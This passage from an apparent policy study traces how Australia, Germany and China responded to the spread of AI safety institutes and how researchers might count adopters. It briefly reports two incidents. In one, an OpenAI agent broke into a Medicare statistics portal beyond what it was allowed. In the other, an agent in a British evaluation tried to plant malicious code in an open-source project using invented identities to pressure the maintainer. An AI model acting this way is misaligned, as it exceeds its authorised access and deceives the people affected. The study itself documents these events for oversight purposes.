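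Foreign influence on Kenya is clear, but little of it concerns institutes. Kenya's strategy drew on the AI policies of the European Union and the United States and on the African Union's continental strategy. Britain helped with the policy workshop, and its High Commissioner spoke about the two countries' partnership at the event on the safety report. Membership let Kenya be heard by governments that test models it does not build, and required little of it. This fits summit coordination in the weak sense, since the meeting gave Kenya a place in a group but the group did not make it create anything at home.

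### Australia: eighteen months from promise to announcement

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the Network that November, but its ministers did not announce an institute until 25 November 2025. According to MLex (2025), Tim Ayres, the industry minister, and Andrew Charlton, his assistant minister for technology, said it would open in early 2026, monitor and test new AI technologies, and share information about their risks.

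The fullest account of the decision is *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a briefing for ministers that officials at the Department of Industry, Science and Resources completed the day before the announcement. The department released it the following year under freedom of information law, with several passages blacked out. In the legible passages, officials gave no reason for the eighteen-month delay since Seoul. They called the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI" and noted that the government would set out its position on regulation a week later, in a National AI Plan. In March 2025 hundreds of Australian experts and public figures had asked for an institute together with binding rules for high-risk AI. The most likely explanation for the delay is therefore that ministers treated the institute as part of a larger argument about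 regulation and held it back until they had settled that argument. Korea, which signed in Seoul on the same day, opened its institute six months later, before its parliament had passed an AI law.

Insufficient preparation may have added to the delay. Officials told the ministers that planning was well advanced, but their timetable for the week of the announcement included writing the plan to establish the institute, setting up a project board and starting to plan recruitment. They had drafted the press release on 20 and 21 November. The department already had staff who monitored AI risks and dealt with foreign institutes, but it still needed technical staff and computers for testing models. It expected to start testing frontier AI in-house by 30 April 2026.

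The officials wrote that the institute would reaffirm Australia's commitment to international partners as a signatory of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris texts. They also mentioned the Network's next meeting, in San Diego on 4 and 5 December. The unredacted passages do not mention any foreign institute's design, budget or results, though the redacted ones may. This is what summit coordination predicts, although the summits did not hurry Australia much. Domestic events determined the date of the announcement, which fell in the country's AI Week and coincided with an industry conference at the National Press Club in Canberra.

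Commentators outside the government compared the Australian institute with those abroad. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, presented the announcement as following the European Union, the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. In a law firm's note to clients, *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, Lundie (2025) described the British institute's functions and expected the Australian one to adopt a similar focus. Neither source cites an Australian official who had studied the British institute, so they don't show that Australia copied Britain.

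Australia's AI Safety Institute was designed to be more closely involved in regulation than Britain's. Information Age reported that it would help ensure that companies complied with Australian law and would advise on where legislation needed updating. The institute lists supporting regulators as one of its three goals, alongside testing new models and shaping AI development and governance in Australia's interests. The difference probably arose because the government chose to rely on the institute in its regulatory plan, since nobody has documented that Australia was applying a lesson from abroad.

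### Australia: the Medicare incident

The institute was slow to start. ABC News (2026) reported in May that Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, had started as its first general manager. The department confirmed the appointment but gave her title as general manager for AI governance and said her team was "working to establish" the institute. The target date for in-house testing had passed a few weeks earlier. Conroy also kept a post leading the air force's work on responsible AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute*.

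In June an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted the deputy prime minister calling the impact relatively minor.

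The institute had no part in discovering any of this. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia staff handled the message as an ordinary software vulnerability, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and the institute heard of it. The government had set up the institute to share information about AI risks, but neither OpenAI nor Services Australia routinely reported to it. More researchers or better tests would not have solved that problem, because the gap was in reporting requirements.

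The institute then took part in a rapid review with the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, but did not publish its findings. One recommendation is to consider requiring companies to report AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

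Ministers also proposed a regulator that could impose large penalties. iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reports that planned legislation on AI standards would require companies offering frontier models in Australia to manage serious risks, disclose incidents quickly and allow independent evaluation. Officials told Information Age that the institute would carry out the evaluations (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the people able to do such work would come from. That is a fair question, since the institute was still forming in May and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* had already reported calls in September for more money and staff.

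If parliament passes the law, companies will have a legal duty to allow their models to be examined, whereas the British institute has had to negotiate for access. Australia would also assign testing and enforcement to separate bodies, while the EU AI Office does both. Australian ministers justified the change by citing the incident at home, not the European or British record. This is good evidence of a government revising its institute because of its own experience rather than that of other countries.

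### Germany: why the decision came in June 2026

Germany, which in 2023 was "interestedly taking notice" of the British institute, signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but did not join the Network when it was founded. On 8 June 2026, its National Security Council decided to create an institute. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) present the decision as carrying out the Seoul commitment and note that it took more than two years.

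The commitment alone evidently did not lead the government to act. Kira, a non-profit that studies AI risks, was already asking in March 2025 for an institute on the international model, with scientific independence and no regulatory powers, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (*AI Security Institute* (2025)). In March 2026 the government still told parliament, on a different matter, that it deliberately did not want a new "super-authority" for AI and would use existing agencies to enforce the EU's AI Act (Bundesregierung (2026)).

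Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades in widely used software. The German government at first had no access to it, while the British institute had tested it and published the results. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), by KI Bundesverband, the association of German AI companies, called for a national institute to prepare for AI-enabled cyber-attacks. The association had sent this demand to ministries in early May, a month before the council's decision.

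The day after the decision, the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said he wanted world-class experts who could quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government. He named the British institute as an example to follow, according to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*. This is closer to documented learning than any of the Australian, Kenyan or Indian references, because Wildberger linked a specific foreign institute to a specific ability that Germany lacked and that had been publicly demonstrated two months earlier. But Mythos would have alarmed the German government even if Britain had no institute, so the shock explains the timing at least as well. Wildberger's remark also doesn't show that anyone in his ministry had examined how the British institute works.

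Other German reactions concerned the country's international standing. Bitkom, the digital industry association, welcomed the decision because Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France (Bitkom (2026)). The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said at the launch that the institute would help Germany catch up internationally. Both framed the decision as emulation of other countries, while Wildberger explained it by a practical need.

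News reports also made Germany's borrowing from the British model sound more official than it was. Newswav's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* carried an agency story describing the body as modelled on the British one, and The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* made the same claim in its headline. The Decoder relied mainly on the association Bitkom, which wanted the institute to follow the British example "as closely as possible". The government has so far followed that wish only in part.

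### Germany: what the institute should do, and for whom

The institute started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 as AISI Deutschland, a name whose last letters stand for both "security" and "safety". It began as a virtual body drawing on two agencies. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles protection against attack and misuse, and the Federal Network Agency handles safety, meaning protection against unintended faults.

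Germans have used "safety" for different things in this debate. In June the news agency dpa-AFX illustrated the word with a service that suggests a horror film to someone who asked for a children's film. In August it used a self-driving car that notices an obstacle too late and a medical system that overlooks a tumour. In the proposals that Pralle and colleagues review, the word chiefly covers the loss of human control over AI systems and AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which are close to the British institute's concerns. An institute would need different staff for each kind of problem.

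The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind. The digital ministry has since promised a second phase with a wider remit covering the opportunities of AI as well as its risks. Bitkom wants a narrow mandate on the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Wählisch reports that researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) want it to cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and healthcare. Pralle and colleagues would extend the security mandate to specialised systems, such as genome-trained models that could help someone design a pathogen, but they concede that a wide definition could give the institute too much to cover.

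Pralle and colleagues' strongest argument for settling the institute's scope soon is that developers may withhold unreleased models from a body that could later enforce rules. The BSI has said the institute will not regulate, which partly addresses this concern. But the Federal Network Agency is also central to Germany's enforcement of the AI Act, which lets it ask the European Commission to use its powers over general-purpose models. A company might fear that what it shows the institute in confidence will be used to support such a request. The BSI also has its own enforcement powers in information security. Pralle and colleagues therefore suggest that the institute give these two agencies only general findings and withhold confidential information about particular developers.

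Germany has thus adopted the British principle, but its arrangement for now undermines it, because the German institute is staffed by people on loan from two enforcement bodies, while the British one has no enforcers on its staff. The French and Japanese institutes are also built from existing bodies, and by August German officials had been in contact with both French and British counterparts. Nobody in the German government has said that they preferred the French form, though, and the March speech on the AI Act suggests a simpler reason, that the government generally prefers to use existing agencies.

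OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), another entry in the lobbying register, records that the company supports a German institute and offers its experience from abroad. OpenAI already works with the British and American institutes, so it could carry methods and expectations from one country to another, as DiMaggio and Powell expected mobile professionals to do. It also has an interest in what it recommends, since a scientific partner without powers would constrain it less than a regulator would.

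### Germany: legal form, pay and location

The debate about pay draws most directly on British experience. Pralle and colleagues note that the British institute can pay more than the rest of the civil service, and they doubt that ordinary German public pay would attract the same people. A federal rule bars bodies that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. Bitkom's position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), argues for an exemption. Proposed budgets, from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, are also close to the British figure.

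Pralle and colleagues think the best legal form would be a limited liability company (GmbH) owned entirely by the federal government. They cite the precedent of Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation, which funds high-risk inventions. A 2023 law allows that agency to decide for itself when there are compelling reasons to pay above the usual limit. The law also lets it carry 30 per cent of its annual federal money into later years, which would suit an institute whose subject can change within months. The government would still appoint the director, could give instructions and would have full rights to information.

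The argument's proponents admit that the company form brings none of these freedoms by itself, because parliament would have to grant them in a separate law, as it did for the innovation agency. They leave open whether a public body could get the same freedoms. In July 2026 the government told parliament that it could not yet give details of the institute's permanent legal form. So the best-documented British lesson in the German debate, that an institute needs freedom to hire, remained a recommendation from outside government.

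The choice of Berlin was easier to defend on practical grounds. An institute that advises ministers at short notice, sometimes with classified material, benefits from being near them. Pralle and colleagues compare its location with that of the British institute in London. They also mention Germany's foreign intelligence service, which moved its headquarters to Berlin for similar reasons and would have been a sufficient example on its own.

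Other cities still hope to host the institute. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of parliament for Dresden and Darmstadt. The Saarland, a small western state that is trying to replace old industries with technology, offered to help with the institute's rent in Saarbrücken, where the DFKI and a large cybersecurity research centre have sites. The government has not chosen a site for the second phase, and Germany has a long tradition of spreading federal institutions across the country. The Saarland's economy minister has said the state will try again.

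Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, has drawn up the most explicit list of foreign lessons for Germany, including lessons from failures. One failure occurred in July 2026, when an AI agent in a British evaluation tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project and invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and was not actively watching them. It disclosed the episode and began changing its testing practices. Wählisch recommends that Germany begin with strict limits on outside access and constant monitoring, and that it decide in advance which authority must act when a test reveals a serious danger. He also advises stable funding and freedom to publish, citing the Trump administration's new name and mission for the American institute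 as a warning. He published his advice three days after the German institute opened, and the government has not yet said which of it, if any, it will follow.

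## China's national association in place of a government institute

China met the conditions that preceded institutes elsewhere. Its companies build some of the world's most capable models, the release of ChatGPT alarmed its leaders, and its officials attended the summits. At Bletchley it signed the main declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, but it did not join the separate statement on testing. In February 2025, eight existing organisations launched an association that its leaders describe as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, but the government has not founded one like Britain's.

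The fullest account of how this happened is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. It draws on dozens of interviews and several hundred Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

### The Chinese AI Safety Network of 2024

Chinese representatives attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the statement in which other governments promised to build a network of institutes. The idea of a Chinese institute surfaced publicly in June, when Max Tegmark, an American professor who campaigns on AI risk, raised it at a Beijing conference and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. The same month Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had warned the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, announced a "Chinese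 AI Safety Network". In September he showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly the counterpart of an institute.

Analysts had good reasons to doubt that the government was behind these projects. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, describes a website that existed by September 2024. The site had the same Chinese name as the later association but did not identify any person or organisation behind it. In late October and early November, several Chinese and foreign policy experts in Beijing still said that China had not announced its equivalent of an AI safety institute.

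Other groups were competing for the role. Shanghai had set up a safety institute in July, and in September Zeng himself opened one in Beijing. The Beijing institute shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. The competition suggests that the national position was still vacant.

Zeng's slide nevertheless used, in English, the exact name that the official association took in Chinese five months later. He may have known what officials were discussing, or they may have adopted a name already in use. Either way, his 2024 network looks more like an early bid than the first stage of a government body.

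### The association launched in Paris

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) made its debut on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. Its members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which are research institutions;
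- two bodies under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which is a think tank, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID).

The institutes that Beijing and Shanghai had just created are not among the members. CCID is the surprising member because it had done little work on AI, though it coordinates more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development interests.

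At its launch the association named ten experts on its website but no director. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua, where most of its leading figures are based. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, has warned audiences in China that AI could eliminate humanity. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs a security research centre at the university, is not listed on the website but has been the association's main public voice.

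The association's relation to government has become clearer since its launch. Xue's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua wrote in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that the members had formed the association with government support, but named no ministry. Singer and colleagues guessed that the backer was the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. By October 2025 an NDRC official had publicly confirmed that the government supported the association, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers. Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese AI policy, has since written that he and others were told the association comes under the NDRC, although it is not formally part of the government.

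The association's stated purpose is narrower than that of any institute in Europe or East Asia. Its members say it represents China in dialogue and collaboration with AI safety institutes around the world. For months its website was only in English. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues read as an effort to suit two audiences. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", and Xi Jinping often talks about balancing security with development.

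In the document they presented in Paris, the founders proposed that the United Nations should be the main forum for AI governance and that national institutes should discuss common risks and share good practice. They also called for warning thresholds for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential dangers. France and India had announced their institutes a few weeks earlier without mentioning loss of control of AI, so the Chinese text was closer than either announcement to the concerns raised at Bletchley. But it did not commit the members to anything, including testing models.

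### What the association has done

Most of its visible work has been meetings. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, according to the *World AI Conference Recap* by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. There it also reissued company commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had published the previous December. Seventeen firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, had signed the original, which closely followed the promises AI developers made at the Seoul summit. The new version gave slightly more weight to frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not listed as a signatory. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul promises had kept them by October 2025, and compliance elsewhere was also patchy.

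*Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026) describes the latest event on record, a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. More than 70 people came, including science officials from foreign embassies and visitors from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. They discussed how to assess frontier models and how countries might recognise one another's standards. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for grading how well organisations manage AI safety.

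The members therefore did the technical work at the workshop. None of these accounts mentions an evaluation published in the association's own name, and in October 2025 it still had no staff or budget of its own. The association also appears little in Chinese policy news. Between May and October 2026, the headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered a new national risk framework, warnings from the regulator and talks with the United States, but never named the association. Headlines are a crude measure, but Concordia AI follows the subject closely and would have had good reason to feature the association.

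### Why China chose this form

The best-supported explanation is that China wanted a body that foreign institutes would deal with. Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after Xi and Donald Trump met in May 2026, reports that foreign contacts told China in 2024 it would need an institute even to be considered for the Network. Chinese specialists who cared about AI safety began pressing their government to create one.

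This condition cannot have been a general rule, because the Americans invited Kenya and Australia to the Network's first meeting when neither had an institute. The contacts, whom Sheehan does not name, may have misjudged the hosts' intentions, or they may have given a polite reason for a political exclusion, since some American officials had reportedly opposed inviting China even to Bletchley.

Fear of rejection also held China back. In November 2024 Elmgren and Guest, in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, pointed out that it would be embarrassing for China to copy a Western type of institution in order to join a Western-led group and then be refused. They also thought that following a trend set by the US and the UK would conflict with China's ambition to lead on AI governance. An association of universities and laboratories reduces both risks, because it looks different from the British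 model and no ministry would be publicly embarrassed if foreign governments ignored it.

Rivalry within the bureaucracy also favoured a coalition. Sheehan was told that parts of the bureaucracy competed through the summer and autumn of 2024 to control the new body, and Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from choosing between them. Elmgren and Guest had written three months before the launch that China might form a consortium from existing organisations, so the explanation is not just hindsight. The agreement among these accounts is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Elmgren and Guest also co-wrote the Carnegie study and the analysts probably spoke to some of the same people in Beijing.

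China also had less need for a new body to gain access to models. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, already requires developers to register certain models and test them before release, whereas the British institute has to ask developers for access. But for most of the past five years, the CAC has looked mainly for politically unacceptable content. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, identified other state-linked testers. CAICT ran a platform that checked models for bias, violent content and breaches of "public order and morality". The Shanghai laboratory had built a benchmark that included help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The existing testers can explain why China didn't need a new agency to gain access to models, but they explain less well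 why no agency had the task of studying the most dangerous abilities.

That gap probably reflects the government's priorities. According to Sheehan, China's leaders were alarmed after ChatGPT by how far their companies lagged behind American ones, so they eased pressure on the technology industry and put the NDRC in charge of coordinating AI policy. The association's reported place under an economic planner fits this history. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated research institute ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it is unlikely soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. However, a preference for development does not by itself explain why China created an association, since India and France had similar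 preferences and still announced institutes, and a government that cared only about growth could have created nothing.

### Non-adoption, a borrowed role or a scattered equivalent

Strictly speaking, China has no AI safety institute, because its national association has government backing but does no testing itself. Some writers, including those at AI Frontiers, still count China among the countries with institutes because they require only government backing and a focus on AI risks.

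A different argument is that several Chinese bodies together do the work of an institute, without a single organisation. The evidence for this has grown. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as strategic deception and help with weapons. In 2026 TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes national cybersecurity standards, set up a working group on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, chairs the group, with deputies from CAICT, a national cybersecurity response centre, a police research institute and a security-testing centre. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou urged members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore whether countries could recognise one another's test results. CAICT has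 also invited companies to register for its first round of safety assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

These bodies differ from the British institute in important ways. The Shanghai laboratory exists chiefly to advance Chinese AI and support its industry, so it is a less independent examiner than a team that builds no models. Singer and colleagues found the quality and nature of some members' evaluations unclear. No single office is publicly responsible for collecting the results and explaining their overall meaning to ministers. But the CAC can compel tests, and a working group that writes standards for it may eventually influence companies more than an adviser without powers could. The Chinese state therefore does a growing share of an institute's work, but most of these organisations predate the association and would exist without it.

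The association is best understood as an imitation of the institutes' outward role. Its founders launched it abroad, described it in English as an equivalent of the institutes, and gave it only one function, talking to foreign institutes. That role is useful only while foreigners use it, and governments have found other channels. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that China and Britain held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in 2025. China and the United States agreed to hold one in May 2026. When Sheehan proposed whom American officials should meet, he suggested the CAC for model testing and the NDRC as a possible head of the delegation, but assigned no topic to the association.

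China has also set up an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia among them. A commentator in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* had predicted that it would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. The association was still active two days after the signing, when it held its Shanghai workshop. Xi presented the new organisation as a response to the Global South, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and most governments that test frontier models are not members. It can win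 China supporters, but it cannot easily replace technical talks with the British or American governments.

### What the case implies for each explanation

China's response to ChatGPT is hard to reconcile with the idea that a common shock explains the spread of AI safety institutes. Chinese leaders saw ChatGPT as a warning that their country was falling behind, and they responded by coordinating industrial policy and softening a draft regulation. British ministers also focused first on national capability, in the spring of 2023, and turned to safety testing only later that year. The same event can therefore lead to quite different institutions, so something else has to explain why so many governments chose a safety institute.

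China went to every summit, but attendance was not enough to produce an institute. It did not sign the Seoul statement and was not among the Network's ten founding members. A government that joined the Network would have had to provide a contact point, whereas China created one in the hope of being admitted. Singer and colleagues conclude that ideas about AI safety can spread without formal international institutions. Sheehan's account weakens that conclusion, because the wish to join a formal network seems to have moved the bureaucracy to act.

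The case supports emulation only in part. China adopted the label and the diplomatic function, as Meyer and Rowan would expect of an organisation seeking legitimacy, but it avoided an exact copy because the model came from rivals. Emulation may be weaker between competitors than between allies, even when both sides respect the form. DiMaggio and Powell's point about professionals fits better. Yao and Xue had written with Western researchers about extreme AI risks, Zeng had signed a statement with them on the risk of extinction from AI, and all three then helped to build the association. They supplied the idea and the international contacts, but their concern had not led to a national body until the Network gave officials a reason to want one.

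There is little sign that China learned from the results of foreign institutes. The founders' document noted that other countries had created such bodies but cited none of their findings. The clearest technical borrowing was by the Shanghai laboratory, which used the British institute's testing software, Inspect, for its 2025 evaluations. Inspect is public, so the laboratory could use it without a national institute or a seat in the Network.

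## Deciding which countries count as adopters, and from what date

Some writers count China among the countries with an AI safety institute and others do not. They mostly agree on what China has done but disagree about what an institute is. Researchers try to settle such disagreements in advance with coding rules, which are written instructions on what evidence to accept when classifying a case. With only about a dozen cases, the choice of rules can determine a study's result, because adding or removing one government changes the number of adopters by nearly a tenth and may also change which governments seem to have adopted early.

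### Published counts

In June 2024, OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, a commentary from a finance think tank, counted four national institutes, in the UK, the US, Canada and Japan. The OECD essay *AI Safety Institutes* added Singapore a month later. By October, Araujo and colleagues counted seven, only three of them in their first wave. In November, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) listed ten participants in the Network's first meeting.

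The ten were the earlier seven plus Australia, Kenya and South Korea, none of which had a working institute when the meeting opened. The number rose from seven to ten because the two counts used different criteria. The count of seven is also inconsistent, because it includes Canada, which had promised money for an institute but had not yet opened one, and leaves out South Korea, whose president had promised one in May.

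Some counts only repeat others. Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024) lists the same seven jurisdictions as Araujo and colleagues, but it is an article about their study, so it does not independently confirm their count.

Later lists name more countries but are no more reliable. A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in 2026 lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as having formed institutes similar to the British and American ones. It omits Korea, which had opened its institute more than a year earlier. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) describes a "second wave" in India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel, although the German government had not yet decided to found an institute.

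### Five rules for counting

These lists rest on at least five different ideas of what an adopter is:

- By name: when the government founds or designates the body, it calls it an AI safety or security institute, in any language.
- By function: the body's main stated task is to test advanced AI models or develop ways of testing them, whatever its title.
- By government mandate: a national government or the EU has given the body a task in AI safety through a public act, such as a law, a formal decision or a ministerial announcement.
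- By Network membership: the jurisdiction was one of the Network's ten founding members in November 2024.
- By working capacity: the body has staff and has published at least one evaluation of an AI model under its own name.

The table applies each rule to thirteen jurisdictions as they stood in late 2026. "No" means the public record does not document the feature, so a later document could overturn it. "Unclear" means there is some evidence but not enough.

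| Jurisdiction | Name | Function | Mandate | Network | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| United States | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Japan | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Singapore | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | yes | unclear |
| Canada | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| France | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
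| Australia | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Germany | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| India | yes | unclear | yes | no | no |
| European Union | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Kenya | no | no | no | yes | no |
| China | no | no | no | no | no |
| Total "yes" | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 2 |

Counting by name and counting by founding membership of the Network both give ten adopters, but only eight jurisdictions are on both lists. Germany and India are only on the name list, and the EU and Kenya are only on the membership list. Two studies could therefore report the same total and disagree about four jurisdictions.

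The capacity rule excludes almost every country. It does not count joint publications, because an institute can put its name to a shared test after doing very little of the work. Counting them would admit more countries. Singapore and Korea are the countries the rule is most likely to exclude wrongly. Singapore has red-teamed a frontier model, and Korean staff have presented their evaluations to Japanese colleagues, but this does not establish that either institute has published an evaluation of its own.

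### The cases that need a decision

Singapore became an adopter in May 2024, when its government chose the model by designating the Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute. Dating adoption from 2022, when the government funded the centre, would make Singapore the first adopter, ahead of Britain, which invented the model. The centre's earlier work belongs in a separate note on what existed before adoption.

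France also has two candidate dates, because its evaluation centre began work in July 2024 and the government announced INESIA in January 2025. Araujo and colleagues could count only the centre. The later date is better for the same reason as in Singapore, but a study of when governments began testing models should use the earlier one. INESIA passes the name test because either meaning of *sécurité* counts.

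The EU AI Office fails the function rule because its main job is to enforce a law, and testing general-purpose models is only one of its duties. Araujo and colleagues included it in their seven and gave three grounds for counting bodies without the usual name: other analyses group them with the institutes, their own governments sometimes describe them that way, and they act as institutes abroad. They compare this with environmental policy, which Brazil gives to a ministry and the US to an agency. The comparison is fair, but two of the three grounds cause problems in a study of diffusion. Relying on earlier lists can carry a mistake from one list to the next. And if acting as an institute abroad makes a body an institute, joining the Network becomes a form of adoption, so the study can't test whether the Network caused adoption.

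Kenya is the clearest example of this second problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) attributes the Network's founding mission statement to "AI safety institutes and government offices", which allows for members that had no institute. According to Adan and colleagues, the Network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, so membership did not certify anything. They proposed full membership for countries with established institutes and associate membership for those just starting out. Kenya should count as a member without an institute.

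China fails all five rules, but it fails the mandate rule only narrowly. It would pass that rule if a coder accepted the government's confirmed support for the national association in place of a public act. A researcher should treat China as a non-adopter and then check whether the conclusions still hold if China is counted as an adopter.

A few other countries appear in published lists without much evidence behind them:

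- Brazil announced an institute for environmental applications of AI at the Paris summit, according to Kore and Dhawan. On that description it fails the function rule.
- Kore and Dhawan include Israel in their second wave. Until a government document confirms a body and a date, Israel's status is unclear.
- Italy signed the Seoul statement but took part in the Network only through the EU, as Adan and colleagues note, so it is not an adopter.

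### Which date to use

A researcher can date a country's adoption from the announcement of its institute, the institute's legal founding or designation, its opening, the appointment of its first director, or its first output. For the US institute, these dates span more than a year. The government announced it on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak's speech. OMFIF dates the institute's launch to February 2024, when it gained its first director. The institute published draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models in July 2024 and its first test of a new model that November.

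The possible founding dates do not always come in the same order. Korea's institute opened in November 2024, but the law that gives it a statutory basis took effect only in January 2026. Japan's institute has no separate legal identity, so it has no legal founding date in the strict sense. The first director's appointment is a poor marker where an institute grew out of an older body. Hogarth was already running the British taskforce, and Singapore's director was already running the centre, before these became institutes.

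The announcement is the best main date for studying diffusion, because diffusion concerns governments' decisions and the announcement is usually the first public sign of one. It must be a government's own statement that it will create or designate a particular body. Signing a joint declaration is not enough. If it were, Australia would count as an adopter from the Seoul summit in May 2024, eighteen months before its ministers announced an institute, and Italy would count as an adopter too.

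Australia also shows how the choice of adoption date can unintentionally settle a causal question. The Indian Express reports that Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders. If Australia adopted in May 2024, her visit came too late to influence the decision. If it adopted when the institute opened in 2026, the visit came first and looks like a possible cause. If it adopted with the announcement of 25 November 2025, a researcher would have to find out when in 2025 she visited to know which came first.

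### Unions, federations and cities

The closest thing to a ready-made codebook is World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of advanced AI. One of its questions is whether each country had a national AI safety institute "or equivalent specialist body". The answers are yes or no, based on evidence up to 31 August 2026, and "no" means that the researchers found nothing. The report also separates adopting a rule from implementing it, which required evidence of action, such as an investigation or an exercise.

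Their results do not provide a count of institutes, however. More than half of the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" for coordination and regulation, the category that includes the institute question. But a country could get the second-highest of the five grades without an institute, while one with only an institute would get the second-lowest. The researchers also list the Network's membership lists among their sources for the category, so a careless coder could wrongly credit Kenya with an institute.

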